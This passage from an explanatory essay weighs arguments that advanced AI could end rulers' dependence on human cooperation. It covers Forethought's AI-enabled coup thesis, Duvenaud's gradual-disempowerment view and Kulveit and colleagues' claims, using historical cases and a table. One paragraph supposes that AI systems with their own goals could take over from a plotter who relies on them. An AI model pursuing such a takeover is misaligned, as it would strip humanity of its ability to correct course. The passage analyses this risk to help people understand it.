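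That lack of precedent makes "blip" a slightly misleading word, because it suggests a return to how things were before. A peasant in 1800 usually had no vote but still had some leverage, because landlords needed people to bring in the harvest. A person replaced by AI could have a vote but no economic leverage, or could have neither. Having neither would be politically worse than the peasant's position, even if the person were much richer.

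Duvenaud is more confident about the direction of change than about the details. According to Wiblin's summary, he sees a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But in the interview he calls parts of his story fuzzy, and he accepts that AI systems that really served their users could help people see the danger and coordinate against it.

### Could a few people use AI to rule everyone else?

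Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Each of these groups can refuse, so power is never entirely in one person's hands.

In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, for example, rebel troops seized Berlin, and the German army would not fight them. But many civil servants ignored the new government's orders, and millions of workers went on strike. The coup collapsed after four days because the plotters did not have enough cooperation to govern.

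Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a leader replace soldiers, officials and workers with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have little effect. The leader could even replace the supporters who had helped in a coup. In an ordinary dictatorship, such supporters expect rewards and might turn on a ruler who disappoints them. The argument applies to both democracies and autocracies, but it depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Its claims about soldiers and officials also depend on governments putting such AI in charge of important institutions.

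This danger doesn't depend on how equally people shared influence before, or on humanity as a whole losing influence to machines. An unequal society may be closer to the danger, because fewer people would have to lose influence.

Even so, rule by a few could lead to rule by AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post of the same study, argues that someone who seized power with AI would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to take over, because the plotter would have to trust the systems and could not easily use humans to control them. Duvenaud expects the dangers to come in the opposite order, with a gradual loss of influence first, as armies automate and citizens lose touch with the state, and then a coup or some other sudden seizure of power.

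The remedies are harder to combine. Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to the most capable AI and avoiding a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. That makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it could also preserve the competition that pushes firms and governments to replace people. Duvenaud thinks lasting good outcomes probably require strong global coordination, but he also finds this frightening because a badly designed world authority could lock in its mistakes. The choice between these approaches depends on whether unchecked competition or concentrated power is the more urgent threat.

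### Did harsh regimes still need people?

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that human institutions have often been terrible. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They reply that all these systems still relied on humans, so people kept some influence over them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. AI could end this dependence on people, so the worst regimes of the past may not show how bad a future one could be.

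This is their strongest reply, because it doesn't require the past to have been fair. But the claim about collapse goes too far. Tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961, and the Communist Party stayed in power. North Korea's ruling family survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands. The Chinese government did change course in the early 1960s, when it imported grain and let farmers cultivate private plots again. It needed a working countryside, but it acted on that need far too late for the people who died.

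The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a regime has to keep enough people alive and cooperative to run the country, but doesn't have to keep any particular person alive. Suppose a ruler needs 30% of the population to grow food, collect taxes and guard the borders. The ruler can neglect or even kill many of the other 70%, especially if they belong to a hated minority, but can't treat everyone that way. If AI reduces the share needed to 1%, this limit protects hardly anyone.

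A lack of limits doesn't give a ruler a reason to harm people. Feeding everyone might cost very little in a rich automated economy, and a ruler might want to be popular or be kind. Duvenaud accepts that keeping humans alive could be cheap. But people would then depend on the ruler's continued goodwill, and they could do much less about it if that goodwill ended.

### Which claims depend on past equality?

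The warning contains several separate claims, and past inequality affects them differently.

| Claim | Does it depend on past equality? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing systems serve most people fairly well | Yes | A system can serve an elite well and neglect everyone else |
| Being needed gives ordinary people influence | Partly | People also had to be able to leave, refuse or organise |
| AI could end a limit on how badly rulers treat people | No | Rulers needed some people's cooperation even in very unequal societies |
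| A few people could use AI to control the rest | No | They could do this in a democracy or an autocracy |
| Humanity as a whole could lose the ability to correct its course | No | Until now, other humans could always replace or overthrow a human ruler |

Kulveit and colleagues could therefore drop the words "fairly aligned" and keep most of their argument. They would need to claim only that governments and economies have always depended on large numbers of people and that AI could end this dependence. This claim is easier to defend, but the loss would then vary greatly from person to person. A Norwegian voter could lose both a real say in government and the protection of being needed, while a North Korean farmer, who has no such say, could lose only the protection.
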